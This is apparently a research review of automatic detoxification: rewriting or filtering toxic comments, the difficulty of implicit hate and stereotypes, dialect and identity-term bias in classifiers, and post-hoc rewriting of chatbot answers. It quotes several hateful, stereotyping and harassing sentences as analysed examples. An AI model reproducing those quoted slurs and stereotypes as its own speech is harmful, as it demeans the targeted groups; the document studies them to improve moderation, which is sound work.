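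The value of the filter depends on whether it removes the right comments. On a sample from Xiaohongshu, its decisions agreed well with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. The results on ParaDetox are less reassuring. DID with DeepSeek-R1 had a P of 94.3% and a D of 96.8% there. By the same calculation, it treated at least 44% of the sentences as non-detoxifiable, even though people had managed to rewrite those sentences to create the pairs in ParaDetox.

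Ke and colleagues also compared DID with DetoxLLM, which successfully rewrote 63.1% of the Jigsaw comments but only 15.0% of those from Xiaohongshu. They attribute the low figure to recent slang and specialised vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that DetoxLLM was trained on English pairs, but the Xiaohongshu comments are in Chinese.

### Who decides that nothing is worth keeping?

DID's criteria are sensible but hard to apply to a single comment. The "trump bump" comment is hostile, but it contains a factual claim that someone might want to answer. A system that filters comments for malice could remove the claim along with the insult.

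How much value a text loses in detoxification depends on what the system counts as valuable. "We are country of losers and abusers" is both a sweeping insult and a bleak opinion about the writer's own country. One person might rewrite it as "our country has failed and treats people badly", while another might decide that nothing remains once the insult is removed.

A comment that seems meaningless on its own can make sense in context. The ParaDetox workers found "some stinks cannot be unstunk" unclear, but it could easily mean that some scandals permanently damage a reputation. Most readers would understand it under a news story about a disgraced politician. DID considers only the text of the comment, and Ke and colleagues suggest adding context in future versions.

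When a text is mistakenly rejected, a dataset loses one training pair, but a platform removes something a person wanted to say. DetoxLLM's warning makes mistakes easier to correct, because a writer who sees it can reject the rewrite or try again, and the writer knows better than a classifier whether the rewrite has lost the intended meaning.

The warning is less useful for the comment about breaking disabled people's necks, since the writer's intended meaning is the problem. But a platform can remove threats and spam under its ordinary rules without deciding whether they can be detoxified. It only has to decide what a rewrite should preserve for comments it would be willing to publish.

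## Can rewriting deal with hate and stereotypes that use no offensive words?

Some of the hardest comments to rewrite contain no offensive words. One example, from a collection of hate speech, is "Disabled people do not want to work because they are unable to." In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), two emotion-detection models labelled it neutral. The hostility is in the claim, so a rewrite can't remove it without changing what the writer said.

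### Implicit hate, stereotypes and microaggressions

Implicit hate expresses hostility towards a group without slurs or insults. It can rely on euphemism, metaphor or shared knowledge, and *MDIT-Bench* (2025) notes that it may even sound positive. The comment about disabled people then proposes making decisions on their behalf, which could pass for concern. *ToxiFrench* (2025) calls this tactic "deceptive benevolence".

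A stereotype is a generalisation about a group. *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (Mun, Vianna and colleagues, 2023) breaks it down into a group, a relation and a quality, as in "women are shallow". Such statements are hard to refute because they don't specify how many members of the group they cover. Someone who believes that women are shallow can treat any number of thoughtful women as exceptions.

A microaggression is a small, often unintended slight. Hallinan and colleagues give the example "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person." The speaker may mean to be encouraging, but the remark implies that people who talk differently won't succeed.

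### Why the usual tools miss them

Word lists can't detect hate or stereotypes in sentences that contain no offensive words. CondBERT, which gives each word a fixed toxicity score, left "ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton" unchanged, because "cotton" is offensive only as a reference to slavery. Most parallel corpora contain few such sentences, so models trained on these corpora don't learn how to rewrite them.

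Classifiers often miss implicit hate too. In an example from *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (2024), a model trained on hate speech recognised an openly misogynous message but not the implicit ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, report average scores from the toxicity classifier Detoxify for three datasets. ParaDetox sentences averaged 0.89, compared with 0.41 for ImplicitHate, a collection of tweets, and 0.33 for ToxiGen, which consists of machine-generated statements about social groups. (The last two collections also contain harmless sentences, which may have lowered their averages.)

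Even a system that recognises the hostility may keep it, because detoxification is supposed to preserve meaning. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used GPT-4 to make explicit hate speech sound subtler while preserving its target and hateful intent, and kept 375 examples after checking the results by hand. The instruction was close to an ordinary detoxification prompt, which also asks for the same meaning in inoffensive words. A rewriting system that follows its instructions can therefore turn explicit hate into implicit hate.

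*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment that complains of having to defend "this clown along with his jewish corruption", which is detoxified to "this guy from his jewish ties". The rewrite removes the insult but still implies that a connection with Jews is shameful.

Sexual harassment can survive rewriting in the same way. One message asks someone how big their "boobs" are and promises to stop if they answer. The 2025 system of Lai-Lopez and colleagues changed "boobs" to "breasts". They would have preferred "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop", which drops the sexual question, the point of the message, but keeps the pressure to answer.

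### The comment about elite degrees

Ke and colleagues give a milder example for DID, their system that decides whether to rewrite or filter a comment. The commenter writes that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees and that marriage doesn't require a Harvard diploma, and ends with a sceptical emoji. DID's language model classifies the comment as mainly a personal opinion with mild gender discrimination, so it can be detoxified. The model then identifies "girls", "obsessed" and the emoji as making the comment dismissive.

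The model's first attempt begins, "Women tend to overvalue Ivy League credentials." This is polite and close to the original, but Ke and colleagues mark it as a failure because it still generalises about women. The successful version begins, "Some individuals highly regard Ivy League credentials", and then expresses doubt that such prestige is necessary for a good marriage.

The successful version no longer contains the writer's complaint. It doesn't mention women, and "highly regard" isn't a criticism. All that remains is the claim that some people value prestigious degrees, which hardly anyone would dispute or bother to post.

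There are other ways to rewrite the comment. The last two versions in this table are invented for comparison:

| Version | Remark about women | Opinion about marriage |
|---|---|---|
| "Women tend to overvalue Ivy League credentials…" | Kept | Kept |
| "Some individuals highly regard Ivy League credentials…" | Removed | Kept, but weaker |
| "Some women I know care too much about elite degrees. You don't need one to get married." | Narrowed to the writer's experience | Kept |
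| "You don't need a Harvard diploma to have a good marriage." | Removed | Kept |

None of these versions removes the generalisation while keeping everything the writer said. An insult such as "your examples are idiotic" is easy to rewrite in non-toxic words with a similar meaning. But when a sentence asserts a stereotype, the closer a rewrite stays to the original meaning, the more of the stereotype it keeps. A developer can lower the required similarity, but that only allows the system to change the statement.

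How much this matters depends on what the writer wanted to say. The last version in the table is a good edit if the main point was about marriage. But if the comment was a complaint about women, the edit removes the point, and the comment should have counted as non-detoxifiable under DID's criteria. A reader can't tell which it was from the text alone, but the writer could say.

### What MaRCo achieved

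Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo, which masks words where a toxic and a non-toxic language model disagree, on three collections of subtle toxicity. The test sets contained 298 quotations from Microaggressions.com, a blog where people post offensive remarks and incidents; 114 Reddit posts about microaggressions from the Social Bias Frames corpus; and 2,011 examples from DynaHate, in which people wrote hateful text that a classifier would miss. The Perspective API gave these average toxicity scores:

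| Collection | Original | CondBERT | ParaGeDi | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions.com | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
| DynaHate | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.323 | 0.277 |

MaRCo roughly halved the toxicity scores, but so did CondBERT, which left the joke about cotton unchanged. The original microaggressions scored so low that many classifiers would have labelled them non-toxic. A fall from 0.272 to 0.141 is therefore weak evidence that rewriting removed the slight.

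The human evaluation showed differences between the systems that hardly affected the classifier's scores. Crowd workers compared the systems' rewrites of 75 texts from each collection's validation set and 75 from its test set, with three workers judging each pair. They rated MaRCo's version less toxic than CondBERT's 2.2 times as often as the reverse, and less toxic than ParaGeDi's 1.9 times as often. MaRCo's lead was larger on the two collections of microaggressions than on DynaHate.

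However, the workers weren't asked whether the rewrites kept the meaning. In the sentence about cotton, MaRCo replaced "cotton" with "up", which removed the reference to slavery and left a remark about picking things up. It also changed a complaint about "so many black people around" to one about "so many people around", a complaint about crowds that the writer hadn't made.

MaRCo also changed "talk like a white person" to "talk like a good person". Hallinan and colleagues say that this eliminates the racial bias and keeps the non-toxic meaning. But the new phrase could still imply to someone who speaks a different dialect that there is something wrong with the way they talk.

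People post on Microaggressions.com to show others what someone said to them, so rewriting the quotations would destroy that evidence. *ToxiFrench* distinguishes quoting a toxic remark without endorsing it from quoting it with approval, but a system given only the quoted sentence cannot make this distinction.

### Bias in the background of a sentence

Rewriting works better when a sentence takes a stereotype for granted but mainly says something else. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, before and after an editor made the wording more neutral. One editor changed "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity" to "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity". The edit removes the assumption that programmers are men and barely changes the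 claim about their careers.

Pryzant and colleagues labelled 500 of the pairs by hand. Only 11.7% involved assumptions about gender, race or another demographic category. Most of the others involved loaded words, such as "pilfered" instead of "based on", or words that made a claim sound more or less certain, such as "revealing" instead of "alleging".

One of their systems first estimates the probability pᵢ that each word is biased. It then changes the vector hᵢ that represents the word inside the rewriting model:

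hᵢ′ = hᵢ + pᵢ · v.

The vector v is the same for every word and acts as a learned signal that a word may need editing. The signal is stronger for more suspicious words.

On 1,000 test sentences in which a Wikipedia editor had changed or deleted a single word, this system made exactly the same change 45.8% of the time. Many of its other edits were also neutral, so this figure understates its success. Crowd workers compared the bias of original and edited sentences on a scale from −2 to 2, where negative numbers mean less bias after editing. The system's edits averaged −0.47 and the Wikipedia editors' averaged −0.55. These results cover all kinds of biased wording, so they don't show how well the system handles stereotypes.

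### When the meaning is supposed to change

Ma, Sap and colleagues (2020) accept in *PowerTransformer* that some biases can't be removed without changing the meaning. They work on stories in which women seem passive. Changing "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" to "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor" gives Mey more agency (the capacity to act and make changes), but it also changes what happens in the story. They argue that a system that had to preserve the full meaning might reword the bias without removing it.

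PowerTransformer hides the verbs that indicate a character's level of agency and learns to restore them from the rest of the sentence and a code for that level. It also trains on ordinary paraphrases. To revise a sentence, the user supplies a different code. The program then chooses each word from the distribution

P = softmax(l + βAw),

where l contains the model's raw scores for all candidate words, Aw picks out verbs with the requested level of agency, and β sets how much to favour them.

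In development tests, a version trained only on paraphrases, without the bonus for suitable verbs, reached the requested level in 30% of sentences. Learning to restore hidden verbs raised this to 77%, and the bonus raised it to 89%. This supports the argument that paraphrasing alone tends to leave a portrayal unchanged. But crowd workers judged that the version without the bonus preserved meaning better than the version with it.

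Ma and colleagues then revised the descriptions of women in 767 film scripts. Men had significantly more agency than women in the original scripts, but women had significantly more in the revised ones, because the program raised the agency of female characters and was not designed to make it equal to men's.

This approach suits fiction better than people's messages. PowerTransformer changed "Allie was failing science class" to "allie was taking science class". A novelist can decide that Allie isn't failing, but the same edit to a message from her teacher would hide the fact that she is.

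### Does it help to state the implied meaning first?

A system must recognise an implication before it can deliberately remove it. Some developers therefore have a model state what a text implies before rewriting it, as DID does. Ke and colleagues use the type of toxicity to guide this step. They expect comments hostile to one gender to rely on metaphor or double meanings more often than harassment does.

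Adding this analysis raised DID's success rate on detoxifiable Xiaohongshu comments by 9 percentage points, while average similarity to the originals fell slightly, from 0.537 to 0.528. This is encouraging, but the test included many kinds of toxic comment, not only implicit ones. It also used a classifier to measure success, and classifiers are least reliable on implicit hostility.

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested a similar idea on biased sentences from the Wikipedia corpus. GPT-4 either rewrote each sentence directly or first explained why it broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy. These results are for prompts that told it to change only what was necessary:

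| Measure | Direct rewrite | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the words removed by Wikipedia editors that GPT-4 also removed | 67% | 82% |
| Share of the words removed by GPT-4 that the editors also removed | 47% | 36% |
| How often readers found GPT-4's version more neutral than the editor's | 70% | 69% |

When GPT-4 explained the problem first, it found more of the biased words but also removed more words that the editors had kept. The 147 readers saw no improvement in neutrality. GPT-4 is now an old model, and biased wording in an encyclopedia is different from hate, but the result suggests that analysis can lead a model to edit too much.

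The model may also infer the wrong meaning. *Tox-BART* (2024) gives an example in which a system had to state the stereotype behind "Oh, you mean you're Chinese, right?" The system answered that Asian people are not smart, which the paper classes as a hallucination.

Newer models can also read more into a text than the writer put there. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) reports stereotypes that Claude Opus 5.5 produced in response to sentences that imply one. For a sentence describing a wheelchair user as always unproductive, one stereotype the model produced was that people with disabilities are less intelligent. The study treats the sentence and this stereotype as expressing the same assumption, that disabled people are less capable. But the sentence didn't mention intelligence, so a rewrite based on this interpretation could respond to something the writer never said.

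Background information may help a model interpret a post. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had a language model write background context for implicitly hateful tweets. This improved a classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed hate and false alarms, by up to 3 points out of 100. They tested only detection, so it's unclear whether the same context would improve rewriting.

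Better training pairs would also help, but machine-written pairs can hide the problem. For *CausalDetox*, Wang and colleagues had the language model Vicuna-13B write a polite and a toxic paraphrase of each sentence from parts of ToxiGen and ImplicitHate. They filtered out blank, irrelevant or nonsensical outputs, which removed none of the polite paraphrases. The filter doesn't check whether a polite paraphrase kept the stereotype, removed it or replaced it with the opposite opinion.

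### Replying instead of rewriting

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful message, for example with facts, a different viewpoint or a warning about consequences. It leaves the original statement in place, so nobody has to decide which parts to keep. But people can still read the stereotype, and some may never see the reply.

Mun and colleagues tested six ways to answer a stereotype. They wrote six replies, one of each kind, to each of ten stereotypes from social media posts, and crowd workers chose the two most convincing. Workers favoured replies that mentioned other qualities of the group or pointed out that its members vary. General condemnation was least often their first choice. In reply to the comment about elite degrees, "Women look for all sorts of things in a partner" should therefore work better than "That's a hurtful generalisation".

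The language models in the study, GPT-4 and Alpaca, often relied on general condemnation, while people gave more specific answers such as counterexamples. Newer models may do better. The crowd workers were judging replies to other people's posts, so their choices don't show what would change the mind of someone who holds the stereotype. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reviewed work in the social sciences and computer science because there was still no systematic understanding of which kinds of counterspeech work best, or under what conditions.

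Detoxification could still be useful for replies to hateful posts. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) found that counterspeech in hateful Reddit forums was about 88% more toxic than other non-hateful replies. Bonaldi and colleagues warn that a hostile tone can backfire or discourage others from joining in. They quote a reply that condemns racism and then swears at the police officers involved. A rewriting system could remove the swearing and keep the objection to racism.

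## Does automatic rewriting treat dialects and identity groups fairly?

A system that misses polite hostility can also rewrite messages that aren't hostile, and the writer's dialect or social group can affect how often this happens. Toxicity classifiers have mistaken dialect for rudeness and the names of social groups for insults. These errors can spread because researchers use classifiers at nearly every stage of detoxification. Dan and colleagues list suppressing legitimate dialect and identity-related expression as a persistent problem in detoxification. However, most of the evidence is about classifiers and text generation, not rewriting.

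### What classifiers learn from their labels

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For example, "he be working" means he works habitually. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that features of AAE correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in AAE or came from people who identified as African American. The annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect seems to be part of the cause. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was in AAE.

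Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing identity terms, such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" was especially common in toxic comments, so the classifiers learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity.

Such an error could lead CondBERT, which masks words with high toxicity scores, to edit the wrong word. Suppose it scores "idiot" at 1.0 and "gay" at 0.6. The masking threshold for "I'm a gay man, you idiot" would be half the highest score, or 0.5, so CondBERT would mask both words. It might then replace "gay" with "young", which is fluent and inoffensive but changes what the writer said about himself.

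Slurs are harder still, because members of a group sometimes reclaim them and use them among themselves without contempt. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on tweets that annotators had labelled from the text alone, without information about the author or conversation. The test data included 553 tweets with slurs, reclaimed slurs or outdated terms for minority groups. The classifier labelled about 86% of the harmless ones as toxic.

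That figure is based on very few tweets. The reported error rates and F1 scores are consistent only if 14 of the 553 tweets were labeled non-toxic, which means the classifier got 12 of those 14 wrong. The labels may be the bigger problem. Annotators had marked the other 539 tweets as toxic, and a classifier trained on similar labels gets almost no examples of harmless uses of these words.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the classifier on 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race. It flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. The difference shows bias only if both groups post toxic tweets equally often, which the researchers assumed.

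Dialect still affects how newer language models classify sentiment. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open models 17,479 AAE tweets and versions of them in standard American English. It also translated the standard versions back into AAE, to check whether a model's label stayed the same when the wording changed but the dialect didn't. Four of the models were fairly stable. When these four gave both AAE versions of a tweet the same label, they gave the standard version a different one 13% to 21% of the time.

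Of the other two models, Llama 3.1 70B did so in 48% of cases and a version of DeepSeek-R1 in 42%. But the published figures imply that their judgments also differed on about half of the posts when both versions were in AAE. Much of their inconsistency therefore has little to do with dialect. No comparable test of toxicity classifiers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

### The people who write the polite versions

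A rewriting model can also learn to standardise language from its training pairs. Logacheva and colleagues didn't ask the ParaDetox workers to correct anyone's English, but the workers often standardised spelling and made colloquial phrases more formal. In one accepted rewrite, a Reddit user's "dude ham sandwich is the good sh\*t" became "The ham sandwich, buddy, is the bomb." Only the swear word needed to change, but the worker also added an article and replaced "dude" with "buddy".

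Some workers used euphemisms even for neutral words such as "dead" and "penis", and Logacheva and colleagues concluded that these workers considered any sensitive topic inappropriate. A model that learns to do the same could alter an ordinary message about a crime or a medical problem. These workers might also avoid words for sexuality, race or religion, although the paper doesn't report how often they removed such words.

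One quality check may have encouraged workers to use standard spelling. A program split each answer into pieces, breaking up words it didn't recognise. The researchers rejected answers with more than twice as many pieces as words and banned the workers who submitted them. The limit was generous and meant to catch gibberish, but keeping unusual dialect spellings would have brought a worker closer to it than correcting them.

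The scores may also favour rewrites that change dialect into standard English. If the 2022 fluency classifier rejects "he be working", a rewrite that keeps this phrase gets a joint score of zero. Under the later versions, a system that keeps the writer's dialect can lose points if the human reference is in standard English.

### Detoxified language models

The clearest evidence that detoxification can harm particular groups comes from studies of models that generate new text, rather than rewrite existing text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. One method, PPLM, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, the variety more typical of white Americans, and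 by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

Another method, GeDi, steers word choice in the same way as ParaGeDi. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest setting. Crowd workers also judged whether GeDi's or GPT-2's continuations stayed on topic better. They chose GeDi's half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones.

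Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered a model's training data instead. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. Filtering made all kinds of text harder for the model to predict, but the effect was larger for AAE than for white-aligned English. The unfiltered model had predicted texts about actresses and texts about actors about equally well, and filtering created a gap between them.

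Their results also show how a biased classifier can distort the evaluation. After strict filtering, the Perspective API flagged at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of white-aligned prompts, but human raters who judged 100 continuations for each dialect found similar toxicity in both. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the filtered model's outputs that the API scored above 0.5, and many of these were false alarms.

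ParaGeDi and MaRCo use related techniques to rewrite text, so they could inherit the same associations. But both use the original text during rewriting, which should make it easier to keep a harmless identity term or dialect word. The size of the effect in rewriting is unknown.

### What happens to dialect when a model edits

No one seems to have directly tested whether detoxification systems change AAE more than standard English, remove reclaimed slurs or delete harmless identity terms. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) warns that its results don't fully measure harm across communities or dialects, and calls for fairness analysis before anyone uses such systems.

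*AraDetox* comes closest to testing this, because it includes rewrites in Arabic dialects. But its prompts told the models which variety to use, so it doesn't show whether a model would keep the writer's dialect without being told. Even with this instruction, GPT-5's Gulf and Levantine rewrites shared more wording with a collection of Egyptian Arabic than with collections in the intended dialects. This comparison is rough, because topic also affects wording, and no native speakers judged whether the dialects sounded authentic.

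More evidence comes from ordinary editing. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) tested five small open models on texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, with American texts for comparison. A model asked to make a text more professional might change "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" to "Please complete the task & respond promptly". This keeps the meaning of the request but removes its Indian English phrasing and some of its deference.

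The researchers counted how many regional expressions disappeared under this instruction:

| Type of expression | Example | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "do the needful" | 37.1% |
| All | | 53.1% |

The paper also gives a much lower overall rate of about 10%, averaged over texts and prompts. That average seems to include texts with nothing to remove, since the 1,490 texts contained only 624 regional expressions. The 53% in the table is the better guide to what happens to a regional expression.

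Politeness expressions were the most likely to disappear, so a detoxification system that makes text more polite may replace one culture's courtesy with another's. Similarity scores wouldn't reliably detect this change, since Mistral 7B removed the most regional expressions but also had the highest average similarity to the originals, at 0.857.

Studies of other kinds of writing have found similar effects. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models made personal stories more alike whether the prompt said "improve" or only "rewrite". In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), rewriting research abstracts weakened traces of the writers' native languages. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models' edits moved essays far from both the original drafts and the edits people would have made.

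The nearest evidence for AAE comes from the study of six open models, which also tested how the models continue a text. Given the start of an AAE tweet and a choice of two endings, four of the six chose the standard English ending more often. Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63% of the time, and the DeepSeek model was close to 50%. All six assigned a higher probability to the standard ending, but this is weaker evidence of a preference because unusual spellings lower a text's probability in any context. Continuing a tweet also differs from editing one, because a model editing a tweet can copy the original wording.

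### A test that would settle it

Researchers already have some of the material for a direct test. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) contains 346 texts by speakers of the dialect with counterparts in the variety more common among white Americans. Annotators who speak the dialect themselves wrote the counterparts, keeping the meaning and tone as close as possible. A test could have four parts:

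1. Give a rewriting system the harmless texts in both varieties and count how many it changes.
2. Add the same insult to both versions and check what else the system changes when it removes the insult.
3. Swap identity terms in otherwise identical messages, such as "my gay neighbour is late again, the idiot" and "my straight neighbour is late again, the idiot", and count how often each term survives.
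4. Present reclaimed slurs with information about the speaker and audience, and ask members of the group whether each message needed rewriting.

The second part measures the share of dialect features lost. If an AAE text contains F features outside the insult and the rewrite keeps K of them, that share is (F − K)/F. The same model should also paraphrase a version of the text with the insult removed. If it loses 40% of the features when paraphrasing and 60% when detoxifying, the extra 20 percentage points are probably due to detoxification, and the rest to the model's general tendency to standardise English.

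Speakers of the dialect would still need to read the results. A system could keep every feature on a list and produce a caricature.

### What reduces the bias

Correcting biased labels seems to work better than adjusting a classifier already trained on them. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate tweets in African American English into white-aligned English. They relabeled a tweet as non-toxic if annotators had called it toxic but a classifier judged its translation non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

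They compared a classifier trained on the new labels with others trained in different ways:

| Training | Harmless AAE tweets labelled toxic | Tweets flagged, white authors | Tweets flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Training that discourages reliance on dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Only the third of the tweets that were hardest to learn | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
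| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Corrected labels gave the best results for AAE tweets and the smallest gap between authors, but didn't eliminate the gap. The measured false alarm rates may also be too low, because if annotators wrongly labeled an AAE tweet toxic, the test counts the classifier as correct when it makes the same mistake.

The translations sometimes changed more than the dialect. GPT-3 turned "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass" into "don't be mad if I forget about you", which also removed a mildly rude word. The method could therefore relabel a toxic tweet as non-toxic because the translation removed the toxicity. Zhou and colleagues present the method only as a demonstration and recommend translations written by people and labels from AAE speakers or experts. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) also warns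 that annotators from outside the African American community may confuse dialect with offensiveness.

In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) added a classifier specialised in African American English to a general one, which substantially reduced racial bias with little effect on accuracy. A detoxification developer could use such a classifier to choose and score rewrites, but the rewriting model would still need examples of what to preserve. Useful training pairs would keep the writer's dialect in the rewrite, and some would contain harmless sentences left unchanged. The Tatar annotators did something similar by keeping each writer's alphabet.

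Instructions help to some extent. When Navneet and colleagues asked models to preserve regional expressions and cultural voice, their measure of erasure fell by 29% compared with the request for professional English. Making the model copy marked expressions reduced it by 47% in a trial with 200 texts. Generating five candidates and choosing the one with the highest value of

similarity − 0.3 × share of regional expressions removed

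reduced it by 31%. Detoxification systems that already rank several candidates could add a similar penalty.

Another option is to change the model's internal vectors while it writes. For the six open models, researchers averaged the difference between the vectors for AAE and standard versions of the same text, then added a multiple of that average during generation. The models became 18 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose an AAE ending after an AAE opening. In a blind comparison, three native speakers judged the adjusted model's continuation a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original model's in 10%. Nobody has shown that this works for detoxification, where the model must keep the dialect while removing the insult.

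Reclaimed slurs need a different solution, because the text alone often doesn't show whether the speaker belongs to the group. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so generally shouldn't produce reclaimed terms, but that argument doesn't apply to a person's own message. If the system only suggests a rewrite, the writer can keep the reclaimed word and reject changes to dialect. According to research cited in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Black users find unrequested corrections of their dialect hurtful and want to choose when a model uses it.

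Even if writers can decline a suggested rewrite, some groups will be interrupted more often than others. If a tool offered a rewrite whenever Zhou and colleagues' original classifier flagged a tweet, it would interrupt African American authors about 13 times per 100 tweets and white authors about 7 times.

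## How does rewriting work as the last step on a language model's output?

A developer can also have software rewrite a chatbot's answers before anyone reads them. Suppose someone asks why a program crashes, and the model writes, "You forgot to close the file, you idiot." A detector flags this draft, a rewriting program changes it to "You forgot to close the file", and the detector checks the new version. The user sees it if it passes, and otherwise the system can try again or block the answer.

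Rewriting a language model's output is a form of post-hoc editing, because it changes the text after the model has generated it. The editor can also use the user's question to check that the new version still answers it. For example, if a reply gives advice about a file in a contemptuous tone, the editor has to keep the advice but has no reason to keep the contempt, because it doesn't express anyone's feelings.

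Most answers need no editing, so a toxicity detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. Suppose 1 answer in 100 is toxic, and the detector catches 90% of the toxic answers but also flags 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 toxic ones and 198 harmless ones. A rewriting model that changes everything it receives would then alter more than twice as many harmless answers as toxic ones.

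### Who judges the draft?

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) used the Perspective API to detect toxicity. Language models were given 1,000 inoffensive openings from a collection designed to draw out toxic continuations. Perspective scored each continuation, and a program turned the highest score into a sentence such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model then rewrote its text in response. Rewriting stopped when overall toxicity fell below 10%, or after four rounds.

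The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 50% for toxicity:

| Model | No rewriting | Rewriting with Perspective's scores | Rewriting with the model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.2% | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 21.0% | 4.5% | 22.7% |

The loop worked well with outside scores but did not work without them. However, Perspective also graded the results, and this favoured the version that had access to Perspective's scores during rewriting.

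Newer models seem better at judging toxicity themselves. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, published in January 2026, tested how well Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified sentences from ToxiGen as toxic or harmless. The model missed almost none of the toxic sentences and wrongly flagged only 1.1% of the harmless ones. When four small models rewrote their own toxic text without outside help, Perspective rated at most 0.02% of the rewrites toxic.

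These results are better than general research on self-correction would suggest. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) reports that language models, especially small ones, struggle to find and correct their own errors without outside feedback. But *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that success may depend on the task. An insult is probably easier to recognise on a second reading than a mistake in a calculation.

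Each extra round of rewriting helps less. Gou and colleagues got most of the benefit from the first two or three rounds, and *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's repeated corrections settle at a stable level.

### The same model or a separate editor?

A developer can have the model edit its own answers or add a second model for the purpose. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained separate editors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The training data contained questions, models' answers and corrected answers by people, GPT-4 and Llama 2. For a question x, an original answer y₀ and a corrected answer y₁, training minimises

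−log p(y₁ | y₀, x).

The editor is first trained to copy answers unchanged. An editor that can leave a good answer alone does less damage when that answer is wrongly flagged.

Ji and colleagues applied the same editors to 11 models without changing the models themselves. The 7-billion-parameter editor raised harmlessness by an average of 23.8% and helpfulness by 21.9% on two sets of test questions. (The paper's abstract gives 68.9% for helpfulness, which matches the average of two other tests, one of empathy and one of reasoning.) Llama 2 70B Chat, which already had extensive safety training, gained only 2.4% and 4.1% in harmlessness.

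They also compared the editor with two ways of prompting a model to criticise and revise its own answer. These are the changes in harmlessness:

| Model that wrote the answer | Revision prompts from Constitutional AI | Self-Critique | Separate 7B editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +9.7% | +15.3% | +26.9% |
| Alpaca2 7B | +24.1% | +14.4% | +58.9% |
| Beaver 7B | +7.7% | −11.6% | +9.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | +27.4% | +11.1% | +19.5% |

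The separate editor did best for three of the four models, but for GPT-4, both kinds of self-revision raised helpfulness more than the editor did. All these models are old, and a current model might benefit less from a separate editor.

A test on newer models shows what a separate editor can cost. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, collected 426 answers from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that had scored below 7 out of 10 on a combined measure of eight qualities, including safety, fairness and transparency. They tried three remedies, each with up to three attempts:

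| Remedy | Answers that passed | Usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the answer and start again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Give the original model feedback and have it revise | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Give a separate safety-tuned model feedback and have it rewrite | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The original answers averaged 4.70 for usefulness, and the separate editor lowered that score by 22%. Its rewrites were also less similar to the originals (0.76) than the models' own revisions were (0.87).

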